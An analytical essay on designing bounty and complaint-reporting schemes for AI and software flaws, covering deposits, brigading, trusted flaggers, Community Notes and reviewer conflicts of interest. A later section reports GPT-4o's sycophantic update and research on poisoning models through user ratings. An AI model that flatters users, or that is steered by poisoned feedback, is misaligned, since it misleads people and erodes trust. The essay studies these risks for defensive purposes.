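In the $1,000 example, a fee of just over $15 removes the gain from a worthless report, and a deposit would have to be about the same size. At higher amounts, a fee costs good reporters much more than a deposit does. Someone who is certain to be right pays all of a $100 fee but expects to lose only $20 of a $100 deposit. However, the fee is the same whatever the reviewer decides, so nobody has to argue about who deserves a refund. A fee also works for people who won't identify themselves. The Ethereum Foundation's *bug bounty* lets people report under a pseudonym, though they must prove their identity to receive a reward themselves rather than give it to charity.

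Ethereum's burn can be small, even though its rewards go up to $2,000 for minor flaws and $1,000,000 for critical ones, because few worthless reports can meet its requirements for evidence. For most types of bug, the Ethereum Foundation requires a demonstration on a local test network or a reproducible test of the blockchain's state, and rejects tests of isolated pieces of code. It also publishes guidance for AI agents, with a checklist covering scope, severity, the type of demonstration and whether the flaw can be reproduced. A careful reporter can go through the checklist before paying. A report that a chatbot gives harmful answers 8% of the time is harder to verify, so an AI developer that copied the burn would probably need a larger one.

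Other platforms' refund rules fall between these two. Code4rena charged reporters 25 USDC (about $25) and, under the rules in its *Bounties*, returned it for valid reports, including those the company decided not to fix. Reporters whose reports were invalid lost the money, even if they had made an honest mistake. (ZippFeed has since reported that Code4rena is shutting down and that Immunefi will take over its bounty programs.) Under HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements*, some programs charge a fee and refund it only if the report earns a bounty or duplicates a valid one.

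| Scheme | Amount | Reporter gets it back for | Reporter loses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantina | Set by each company | Valid reports, honest mistakes | Spam, exaggerated severity, repeated abuse |
| Code4rena | 25 USDC | Valid reports, including ones the company won't fix | Any invalid report |
| HackenProof's paid bounty submissions | Set by each company | Reports that earn a bounty, duplicates of valid reports | Other reports |
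| Ethereum Foundation | Small burn | Nothing | Every report |

### Who keeps the lost deposits

A reporter who loses $100 is equally worse off whoever receives it, so the choice of recipient doesn't affect deterrence, though it can matter a lot to the reviewer.

A company that judges reports about its own product already saves the $1,000 bounty when it rejects a valid one. If it also keeps the $100 deposit, its gain from rejecting the report rises by 10%, to $1,100. An independent platform that charges the company a flat fee would otherwise gain nothing by rejecting a report, so letting it keep the deposit introduces a bias toward rejection.

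In the illustrative scheme with 1,000 reports, the reviewer rejects 941 of them. If everyone still reported after the scheme introduced a $100 deposit, the lost deposits would bring in $94,100 and nearly cover the $100,000 cost of reviews. But the deposit is meant to deter most of those reports. If only 100 arrive and half are valid, the same reviewer rejects 59, and the deposits bring in $5,900 against $10,000 in review costs. A platform that had counted on the income would be short of money, and it could raise another $2,000 by rejecting 60% of valid reports instead of 20%.

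According to Oyama and colleagues, Cantina keeps the deposits that reporters lose. Cantina's *bounty finding statuses* states that either the triager or the company can mark a report as rejected. Reporters get their deposit back after an ordinary rejection, so Cantina's only financial incentive to misjudge a report is to call an honest but unsuccessful one spam or to call its severity rating inflated. Researchers can take their work to other platforms, which gives Cantina a good reason to treat them fairly, but it could remove the incentive entirely by giving the lost deposits away.

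The company's control over refunds can matter as much as where the money goes. HackenProof counts a report as valid only if it has earned a bounty, so if a company acknowledges a flaw but finds a reason not to pay, the reporter also loses the fee. At Code4rena, the company usually judged reports against itself, and reports closed by default if it didn't respond within 14 days. The rules did not specify what happened to the deposit in that case. A safer rule would return the deposit automatically if the company missed the deadline.

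Sherlock, another platform, advertises the deposits in its *bug bounties* as a way to discourage spam, and leaves the final decision to the company. Under its rules, Sherlock never returns the deposit for a bug that was already public or found in an earlier audit. A company could easily abuse this by claiming that it already knew about a bug, so the rules forbid it to call a report known or duplicate without clear evidence of where the bug was public before the report arrived. AI developers would need a stronger rule, because many of the flaws they know about aren't public. They could store a dated, encrypted record of each known flaw with a third party, who would check it if a dispute arose.

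Burning lost deposits, or giving them to a charity that neither side controls, removes the gain from keeping them. Donating is easier than burning when the deposits are in ordinary money. A scheme could also share the money among reporters whose findings it upheld, as long as they have no part in judging each other. Under any of these arrangements, the company still saves the $1,000 on the bounty. A company that wants fewer reports can also benefit from burned deposits, because a reputation for harsh rejections makes reporters more afraid to risk a deposit.

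### What happens when good researchers leave

Oyama and colleagues extend the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* to examine what happens when a platform's rules deter the people it wants to attract. In that model, expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe bugs. The company pays a bounty if a researcher finds a bug first and suffers a breach if an attacker does.

One model combines deposits, identity checks, demonstration requirements and other burdens into a single cost of participation, called friction. Experts join only if they expect to earn enough to cover it. Each expert's expected earnings fall as more join, so experts join until the last one just breaks even. Attackers face no friction because they never submit anything.

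In the base case, with ten attackers, raising the friction from 0.1285 to 0.1750 (in the model's own units) shrinks the pool of experts from 25.81 to 8.79. Oyama and colleagues chose the two friction values to produce this drop, so it is not evidence about real deposits. The useful result is the effect of the smaller pool. Each remaining expert searches about 17% harder because there are fewer rivals, but total effort still falls by 60%, and attackers win more of the races.

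The company's cost has three parts:

cost = expected damage from attackers + bounties paid + *β* × total search effort by experts

The last term is the cost of triage. The parameter *β* combines the number of reports that a unit of search effort produces with the cost of processing each one. Friction raises the damage term and lowers the other two, so its overall effect depends on *β*.

| Triage burden (*β*) | Company's cost before | Company's cost after | Change |
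|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

The change hurts the company when the triage burden is below about 0.211 and helps it when the burden is higher. Below that level, the company spends less on bounties and reviews, but the added damage exceeds the savings. The platform may not notice that the company's protection has worsened, because each remaining expert's chance of finding a given bug first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, which improves statistics on the average researcher.

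The rise in friction increases a company's costs more when breaches are more expensive. With no triage burden, the increase is 0.51 when a breach costs 10, 1.18 in the base case, where it costs 30, and 11.01 when it costs 100. In this last case, the original bounty is too low to keep any experts in the program after the friction rises.

These results assume that the company leaves its bounty unchanged when the platform changes its rules. If the company instead chooses the best bounty after each change, friction never helps it in the base case, since it could have reduced the number of researchers by paying less. At a triage burden of 0.2, it raises the bounty from 17.34 to 19.67 and keeps 42% of the experts, but its cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99. The cost increase shrinks to zero at a burden of about 0.30, where the best bounty is so low that no experts take part.

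The model leaves out spam, which Oyama and colleagues acknowledge and which is a serious gap in a guide to deposits. Every report comes from an expert's search and costs the same to process, so the results don't include the main benefit of a deposit. The model probably makes friction look worse than it is for a program that receives mostly junk. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same bugs. RAND, a research organization, put the share of bugs that two parties both found at under 1% after 90 days and about 40% after 14 years. Over short periods, losing a researcher may therefore help attackers less than the model implies. The exact threshold is also sensitive to attackers' gains. It falls to between 0.03 and 0.20 when those gains are lowered so that attackers find between 5% and 50% of bugs first.

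Even without knowing *β*, a company can be sure a new rule has helped if the savings on triage and bounties exceed the damage from one breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. If a deposit saves $50,000 and the company loses two such reports, the deposit was worthwhile as long as a breach costs less than $25,000. This test is cautious because it assumes that attackers find every bug the missing reporters would have found. A company would learn much more slowly by waiting for breaches. In the base case, it would need about 112 breaches to detect their increase reliably, compared with 13 reports to detect the drop in reporting.

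For AI developers, the race against attackers applies best to jailbreaks, because people who misuse a model have no reason to tell anyone how they did it. No attacker is looking for the flaw the pharmacist found, but if a deposit deters her from reporting it, patients are exposed to the wrong dose for longer.

### People who can't afford the deposit

Deposits can be a problem for reporters with little money even when reports are profitable on average. With a $100 deposit and an even chance of being right, each report earns an average of $346, but the reviewer rejects 59% of reports. A reporter with $300 to spare has about a 20% chance of losing all of it on the first three reports. A richer reporter with the same findings could absorb that loss and keep reporting. Even a deposit that is always refunded ties up money until the reviewer decides.

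Lawford models an academic journal that can either charge a submission fee or limit every author to the same number of submissions. Authors have many possible papers and know which are their best. Lawford compares the two policies when they produce the same total amount of reviewing. When authors have more papers to send, the fee has to rise to keep that total down, and eventually it can stop some authors from submitting anything.

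Suppose reviewers have time for an average of two reports per person, and a given fee is twice as burdensome for half of the reporters as for the rest. By Lawford's formulas, once everyone has at least eight possible reports, the fee needed to keep submissions within that capacity completely excludes the more burdened half. If each person has exactly eight possible reports, and the value of each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value of the reports reviewed is 0.75 with the fee and 0.83 with a limit of two reports per person instead. The fee does worse because the less burdened half submits weaker reports while the other half's strongest reports are never submitted.

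In Laszka and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, a rate limit was the worst of three remedies. The reporters in that model couldn't rank their findings before checking them, and money mattered equally to all of them. Lawford's result also requires people to judge their own work well, and in practice a limit fails if they can open extra accounts. Institutions have tried both limits and fees. Lawford notes that *California Management Review* added submission fees in September 2026 after finding that its limits weren't enough. The AI conference IJCAI adopted a fee for 2026. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that even a nominal fee can keep out researchers with little funding.

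Stenberg considered charging curl's reporters before the project ended its bounty. In an August 2025 message to the curl mailing list, he listed a contract or deposit as a possible last step if dropping the bounty didn't reduce the junk enough. He suspected that it wouldn't. When he announced the end of the curl bounty, he gave three reasons for not charging:

- Collecting money from people in many countries is complicated and creates continuing work.
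- Disputed card payments, refunds and complaints add more.
- A charge would limit who could or would report, including some people who had found real problems.

He left open the possibility of charging later. But once a project pays no bounties, there is no expected bounty for a deposit to offset, so the deposit mainly discourages people who report for other reasons.

The first two objections are strongest for a small volunteer project. Cantina uses the payment company Stripe, but still warns that its staff must manually recover deposits sent incorrectly, which takes time. A large AI company already bills customers in many countries and could hold a deposit against a customer's existing credit. Reporters who aren't customers would need another way to pay.

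Waivers could answer the third objection if they reach people who can't afford the deposit. HackenProof lets reporters among the top 100 on its leaderboard ask for account credit when they have an urgent issue, and may then fund the submission. This helps people who have probably already earned bounties, but not poor newcomers. Waiving the deposit on a person's first report would help more. A dishonest person could also use this waiver for a worthless report, but would make only $15 on average in the $1,000 example, as long as identity checks stop people from using the waiver more than once. If a report is about a specific prompt, the developer could also rerun the prompt automatically and waive the deposit if the model gives the reported answer again.

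A sponsor, such as a professional association for pharmacists, could instead pay the $100 deposit for its members and read their reports before sending them. It would have a reason to check the reports because it would lose money on bad ones, and it could spread its losses over many reports. If each report had an even chance of being valid, the sponsor would need about 14% of each bounty to cover its lost deposits, plus the cost of its checks. People should probably still be able to submit reports without a sponsor's approval, because an association that depends on an AI company for funding might hold back the reports that would embarrass the company most.

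## Coordinated false reporting and how to discount it

A deposit deters people who report for money, but some people will pay to get the result they want. If every report requires a $100 deposit, a campaign with 100 accounts risks $10,000, which a political party or a rival company could easily afford. A free channel for people harmed by an AI system lacks even that protection.

A brigade's organizers may want to remove an answer, get a model labeled as biased, or bury a true report under false ones. Companies use different terms for coordinated false reporting. Meta calls coordinated abuse of its reporting system "mass reporting" and uses "brigading" for coordinated harassment through messages and comments.

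False reporting campaigns are cheap when a developer acts on the number of complaints. Suppose a developer automatically blocks an answer once 50 accounts have complained about it. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026) puts the cost of keeping a phone-verified account on the social network X at about $3 a month. At that price, the 50 accounts needed to block an answer would cost about $150 a month. The same rule would leave up a dangerous answer that only 20 people see, because it could never collect 50 complaints.

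The organizers may not have to create the accounts themselves. Meta (2026) found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone in Pakistan had mass-produced, probably to stockpile until they had aged. A rule that gives older accounts more weight would do little against these.

### Campaigns in Vietnam and Bolivia

In July 2021, Facebook removed a Vietnamese group called E47, which got its members to report posts they disliked, according to Pearson's Reuters story *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*. That December, Meta (2021), Facebook's parent company, announced that it had removed a separate network for falsely reporting activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government. The network sent hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against its targets. Many of its operators also ran fake accounts that imitated the targets, then reported the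 real accounts as the fakes, according to a passage of Meta's report that Hack Liberty reproduces. The Vietnamese government replied that the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*.

Meta found that this network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts. A filter that detected only accounts of invented people would therefore have missed much of it.

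In Bolivia, Meta found a network linked to the government and the ruling party that combined fake accounts with mass reporting to get opposition figures removed from its platforms, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023). Meta says it has taken down more than 200 networks since 2017, but that total also includes covert influence and espionage operations, and covers only the networks Meta caught. The company removes each network as a whole, which makes it harder for the organizers to come back.

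### Reviewing each claim once

A brigade gains much less from its numbers if a report can only start a review and never decide the result. Facebook handles legal complaints from European users this way. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets anyone notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 653,888 such notices from users between January and June 2025. Facebook acted on 126,561 of them, or 19%. If its reviewers were right, removing content after every notice would have been wrong about four times in five.

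Reviewers also make mistakes. In the earlier example, when each report was reviewed separately, 100 accounts making the same false claim had an 87% chance of benefiting from at least one mistake. Facebook removes these repeated chances by applying its original decision to duplicate notices, but honest reporters lose them too. The table uses the earlier error rates (*a* = 20%, *b* = 2%) and assumes that reviewers err independently.

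| Method of review | False claim from 100 accounts succeeds | Real flaw with five reporters goes unrecognized |
|---|---|---|
| Each report separately | 87% | 0.03% |
| All reports together, once | 2% | 20% |
| All reports together, with a second review after a rejection | 4% | 4% |

The second review is a reasonable compromise, although two reviewers who follow the same guidelines will often make the same mistake.

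Copying the original decision also makes sabotage possible. Someone who wanted to protect a chatbot could file a deliberately weak report of a real flaw so that its rejection would apply to every later report of that flaw. A scheme should therefore reopen a claim when a new report adds evidence, such as a larger sample of answers.

Someone also has to decide which reports belong together. Similar wording, similar timing and links between accounts, such as a shared phone number, suggest coordination but don't prove it. Honest members of a patients' association might all paste in the same template on the same evening, and a dishonest campaign can avoid similar wording by having a language model reword every report. It's safer to group reports by the flaw they allege, because the reviewer can then test the claim without working out who is behind it.

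The signs of coordination are more useful for estimating how many people noticed a problem independently. The earlier discount for repeated runs of one prompt also applies here. If the reports in a group have an average correlation of *ρ*, *n* of them count as about *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent reports.

At a correlation of *ρ* = 0.1, 100 reports count as about nine independent ones and 1,000 count as about ten, so an attacker soon gains little by adding accounts. The same discount can also undercount honest reports. If twenty pharmacists report from one hospital's network, their reports might be assigned a *ρ* of 0.5 and count as about two, even if each pharmacist found the problem alone.

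For this reason, the estimate should affect only how soon a reviewer looks at a claim. A scheme could also reserve some reviewer time for claims with few reporters, since a harm to a small minority will never produce many reports. It shouldn't discard sudden bursts of similar reports, because genuine complaints also arrive in bursts after a bad release.

### Trusted reporters and the EU's rules

Giving more weight to people whose earlier reports were right makes new accounts less useful to a campaign, though organizers can still build up records by filing easy, accurate reports first. Reviewers' past mistakes also distort the weights, as they distort Signal scores on HackerOne, and may mainly affect one group. Suppose two groups of users send reports that are valid 80% of the time. Reviewers wrongly reject 20% of valid reports from the first group and 60% from the second, perhaps because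 they don't understand the second group's dialect. If they wrongly accept 2% of invalid reports from both, the first group's recorded accuracy is 64% and the second's is 32%. A 50% cutoff would exclude the second group, although its reports are just as good.

Article 22 of the DSA instead requires platforms to give priority to notices from vetted organizations, called "trusted flaggers", within their area of expertise (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Platforms must still check whether the content is illegal. National regulators award trusted flagger status to organizations that are independent of the platforms and can show that they identify illegal content competently and accurately. Regulators can also suspend or revoke the status. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*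 (2026) reports that they had designated more than 70 trusted flaggers by May 2026, including the Bank of Ireland for financial scams.

Trusted flaggers account for a small share of the actions platforms take in response to notices. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared official data from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. In their own reports, the platforms attributed about 3,500 actions to trusted flaggers, or 0.3% of the total, and 1.15 million to everyone else.

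However, these counts are unreliable. YouTube reported 84 actions that followed trusted flaggers' notices, while the EU's public database contains one. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions after ordinary notices, but its entries in the database total almost 1.8 million. In *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026), one trusted flagger estimated that the database held fewer than ten of the dozens of reports it had sent.

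Trusted flaggers' notices seem to succeed more often than ordinary users' notices. In the first half of 2025, Facebook acted on 317 of the 401 notices it recorded from trusted flaggers, or 79%, compared with 19% for ordinary users. But because of a technical fault, Meta couldn't tell whether another 339 notices concerned Facebook or Instagram, and none of those led to a removal. If they all concerned Facebook, the success rate would be 43%. Priority also saved little time, since the median time to act was 8.4 hours for trusted flaggers and 9.2 hours for notices in general.

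Results vary widely between flaggers as well. The French organization Point de Contact sent 29,640 notifications in 2025 and had a removal rate of 97%, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact Transparency Report 2025*. e-Enfance (2026), another French flagger, found that nearly three in four items it reported on X stayed online. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a platform can leave illegal content up or remove lawful content to satisfy an official flagger. Such over-removal is one of the main concerns in van de Kerkhof's *Article 22 Digital Services Act* (2025).

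Small groups may have no flagger. Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed people from seven flagger organizations, who described growing workloads but no extra money. One organization had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Another said that Meta let it report only 20 links at a time. Because flaggers must stay within their approved areas, Sekwenz and colleagues expect only some causes to gain a representative.

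An AI developer that copied the DSA's trusted flagger system should have an outside body choose the flaggers, because a company that selects its own can easily leave out its harshest critics. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes 47 voluntary schemes outside the official one, most of them run by platforms, which often chose flaggers by reputation.

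Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to stop processing notices, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. Platforms must assess each case individually. The "manifestly unfounded" standard is high, which protects honest people who are often wrong. Facebook took no action on 81% of ordinary notices, so a rule based on rejections alone would put many of the people who complain at risk of suspension.

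But the rule does little against a large brigade. If 1,000 accounts each file one false notice, no account has filed them frequently. A platform could suspend the accounts only by treating linked accounts as one complainant, but then it might also suspend the patients' association.

### Agreement among people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, weighs ratings by which raters tend to agree with each other. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. When Twitter (now X) launched the system as Birdwatch in 2021, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", which a large enough group could achieve on its own.

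Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced the vote with a model that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The term *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*(rater) is how lenient the rater is. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice usually matches political orientation. The computer infers these positions from the raters' past ratings, so nobody has to label the raters. The note's score, *i*(note), is the support left after accounting for leniency and viewpoint.

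The computer chooses all these values together to minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values:

Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15[*i*(rater)² + *i*(note)² + *μ*²] + 0.03[*f*(rater)² + *f*(note)²]

The penalty on the *i* terms is five times as heavy, so the fit attributes support to shared viewpoints wherever possible. X shows a note publicly if its score is at least 0.40, marks it as unhelpful if the score is −0.08 or lower, and otherwise marks it as needing more ratings.

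In a small example, *μ* is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and five raters are at −0.8 on the viewpoint scale and five at +0.8. In the table, the raters' positions stay fixed and the penalties apply to each rating.

| Ratings | Note's score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| All ten raters find the note helpful | 0.70 | Yes |
| The five at −0.8 find it helpful and the five at +0.8 don't | 0.26 | No |
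| Same split, plus 95 more supporters at −0.8 | 0.23 | No |
| Same split, plus four fake supporters at +0.4 | 0.43 | Yes |

With the raters' positions fixed, the calculation amounts to drawing a line through the ratings from one end of the scale to the other. The score depends on the line's height in the middle, so 95 more supporters at one end don't help. But four fake accounts succeed if their past ratings make them look like raters from the other end.

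The split ratings in the table could just as well come from a true complaint. If a chatbot insults a small religious group and only its members recognize the insult, the complaint won't pass the threshold, however many more members at −0.8 support it. Agreement across viewpoints is a better test for disputes about political bias than for questions of fact. Whether a painkiller dose is dangerous doesn't depend on politics, so the pharmacist's report needs a medical check rather than a vote.

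In a Twitter survey experiment in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes chosen under the 84% rule. A second survey, in April 2022, found a 26% reduction for the model's notes. The first survey may have overstated the model's effect, because Twitter used it to choose among several algorithms, but the second survey's lower threshold for including notes could also explain the smaller reduction. In a live test, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

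But agreement forms slowly, and often not at all. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, examined 1.85 million notes in X's public data up to January 2025. Only 7.9% had the status "helpful", while 88.1% still needed more ratings. Many of those notes may be poor, but an AI developer that waited for this kind of agreement before acting on a dangerous release could wait indefinitely.

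Selvam and colleagues also tested how easily a coordinated group could fake agreement. They simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to imitate a particular viewpoint, and the accounts ended up spread across much of the scale. With fewer than ten added ratings, such a group could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. Ten accounts at $3 each and ten ratings at five cents each would cost $30.50. At that cost, the group could not change any note that raters had clearly rejected. The simulation included only the core model and left out X's other checks, such as detecting accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together.

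The opposite attack, suppressing good notes, may take more people. In a simulation, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that coordinated raters could suppress all helpful notes with a particular slant once they made up about 20% of raters, without affecting notes they didn't target. On X, 20% of raters would be a very large group, but on a panel of 50 reviewers it would be ten people.

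X now also calculates a score from only the ratings it has requested from contributors. If that score differs too much from the overall score, X doesn't show the note. An attacker can't choose which accounts X asks, so if X asked 1% of accounts about each note, the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, and the cost would rise from about $30 to $3,000.

An AI reporting scheme could go further and let only randomly chosen reviewers decide. If a brigade controlled 100 of 10,000 reviewers, its chance of getting a majority on a random panel of nine would be about one in 80 million. But random selection can exclude the people who understand a harm. If 2% of reviewers belong to the affected minority, the panel has an 83% chance of including none of them. The scheme could let members of that group explain the harm to the panel without giving them extra votes.

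### When user ratings train the model

False reports have to get past a reviewer, but when a developer trains a model directly on users' ratings, there may be no one checking the ratings first.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had sensed that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it after users in a trial rated it well. OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained.

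OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's sycophancy doesn't involve an organized campaign. Many people presumably gave a thumbs-up to answers they liked, so a search for coordinated accounts would have found nothing wrong. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

A malicious user could do more specific damage. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that one ordinary user, with only prompts and votes, could cause lasting changes in a model for everyone who used it. The changes included false facts, invented financial news and less secure code. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes earlier research which found that the effect of poisoned preference data grows with the logarithm of its share. Each halving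 of that share therefore reduces the effect by the same amount, so a filter that removes most bad ratings may still leave a noticeable effect.

A developer can protect itself from coordinated false reports by limiting how much any account contributes to training and by using ratings only to select conversations for people to review. It can also ask a random sample of users for ratings, as X does, instead of relying on volunteers. These measures don't protect a minority of users if the developer looks only at the average rating. An update that slightly pleases 98% of users and seriously harms the other 2% could still get excellent ratings, so written complaints need a separate route to a reviewer.

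So many people complained about GPT-4o's sycophancy within a few days that it would have been easy to mistake them for a brigade. A developer can check a surge of complaints by running the old and new versions on the same fresh questions. Suppose the old version fails on 2 of 50 and the new one on 12. If the two were equally good, the chance of so large an increase would be only about 0.4%. A brigade can't produce this result, however many complaints it files, because it can't make the new version do worse on questions that a reviewer has chosen. The reviewer does need to know what to test for, and the complaints can help with that. OpenAI's evaluations before the release had missed the sycophancy, but a reviewer could have used the complaints to decide which questions to write.

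## Who chooses, pays and checks the reviewer

A test on fresh questions can settle a dispute only if the person running it is willing to report an unwelcome result. Often that person works for the developer, earns money from it or needs its permission to see the evidence. Any of these ties can raise the false rejection rate, *a*, even if nobody tells the reviewer to cheat.

### What each kind of reviewer gains

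When a developer's own staff judge reports, the company keeps the $1,000 bounty each time they reject a valid report. The staff don't receive this money, but the company decides their pay and promotions. But they know the system best and can check its logs, so there is good reason to involve them even if somebody else makes the final decision.

A bounty platform is separate from the developer, but the developer is its customer and the reporter isn't. Suppose a developer pays a platform $60,000 a year, and each ruling in a reporter's favor raises the chance of losing that contract by one percentage point. Each such ruling then costs the platform $600 in expected revenue. The platform needs reporters too, but they usually leave one at a time, so losing one matters less than losing a large customer's contract.

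A freelance reviewer who earns an extra $50 for each acceptance, or for each rejection, has a reason to prefer that verdict. A flat fee removes this bias but rewards haste. In the illustrative scheme, where only 5% of reports are valid, a reviewer who rejected everything unread would be right 95% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the careful reviewer with *a* = 20% and *b* = 2%. The difference is so small that a manager who tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice that the scheme had stopped finding flaws.

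An outside evaluator, such as a nonprofit testing group, has no stake in the bounty, but it needs models, logs and people to explain them, and the developer controls access to all three. A developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time, so even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

### What reporters complain about

Many reporters already distrust the people who judge their work. In *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bounty hunters what affected their participation, had 159 rate how important those factors were, and interviewed 24. The hunters rated slow or missing replies as the biggest challenge, followed by dissatisfaction with companies' responses. Duplicate reports and poor support from platforms also ranked near the top.

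Of the 24 interviewees, 16 had disagreed with a company's evaluation of a bug, usually over whether it counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. Eight thought reviewers had misunderstood reports, but five suspected companies of tricking bug hunters to avoid paying. One described a pattern in which the company asks for more information, fixes the bug, lowers its severity rating, pays less than expected and stops answering.

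These interviews can't show how often companies cheat. Six interviewees admitted that hunters' reports are sometimes unclear, and people tend to overrate their own work. The data are also old, since the first survey ran in 2019. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 comparison of HackerOne reports is newer evidence that reviewers treat similar reports differently, but it doesn't show a motive either.

Even so, a scheme can address some of the complaints with little effort. It should set a deadline for answering reports and count any that are still unanswered after the deadline as rejections. Otherwise, ignored reports are left out of the false rejection rate. If a developer accepts 60 of 100 valid reports, rejects 20 and ignores 20, its recorded rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%, although it rejected or ignored 40% of the valid reports. The scheme should also record the severity before the developer starts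 on a fix, while the developer still needs the reporter's cooperation. For duplicates, four interviewees said that being added to the original report, even without payment, reassured them that the company wasn't lying.

Platforms offer mediation, but they generally can't overrule the company. Five interviewees described mediation positively, saying mediators had helped explain technical problems to the company. Eight described it negatively. Four of these eight thought platforms favored the companies that pay them, and two said a platform had ignored their requests for mediation. Akgul and colleagues recommend that platforms publish the outcomes of mediation and consider insurance that pays hunters when a company won't accept the result. A platform that funded this insurance could lose money by siding with a hunter, so a separate insurer would be safer.

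Distrust also costs the developer reports. Two interviewees said they might not report a potential bug at all, to avoid an argument about scope.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix a reviewer's conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollution. On paper, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

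*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost around $800. Many auditors evidently skipped measurements and made up the results.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly selected the other 233 for four changes:

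- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
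- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors' reports with independent measurements.

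| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the back-checks found that 59% did. A reading just under the limit made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though a surplus of readings just under the limit shows some auditors were still altering their results.

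Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the change.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules, mostly because they had reduced water pollution. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimate falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, because a few readings at plants under the old rules were extreme, but the researchers had other evidence that these readings were genuine.

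The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants received all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If plants could still choose who audited them, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old prices, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

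The evidence that pay for accuracy helped on its own is weaker. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new rules, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began. But the researchers didn't randomize when it began, so something else that changed in the same season may have caused the jump.

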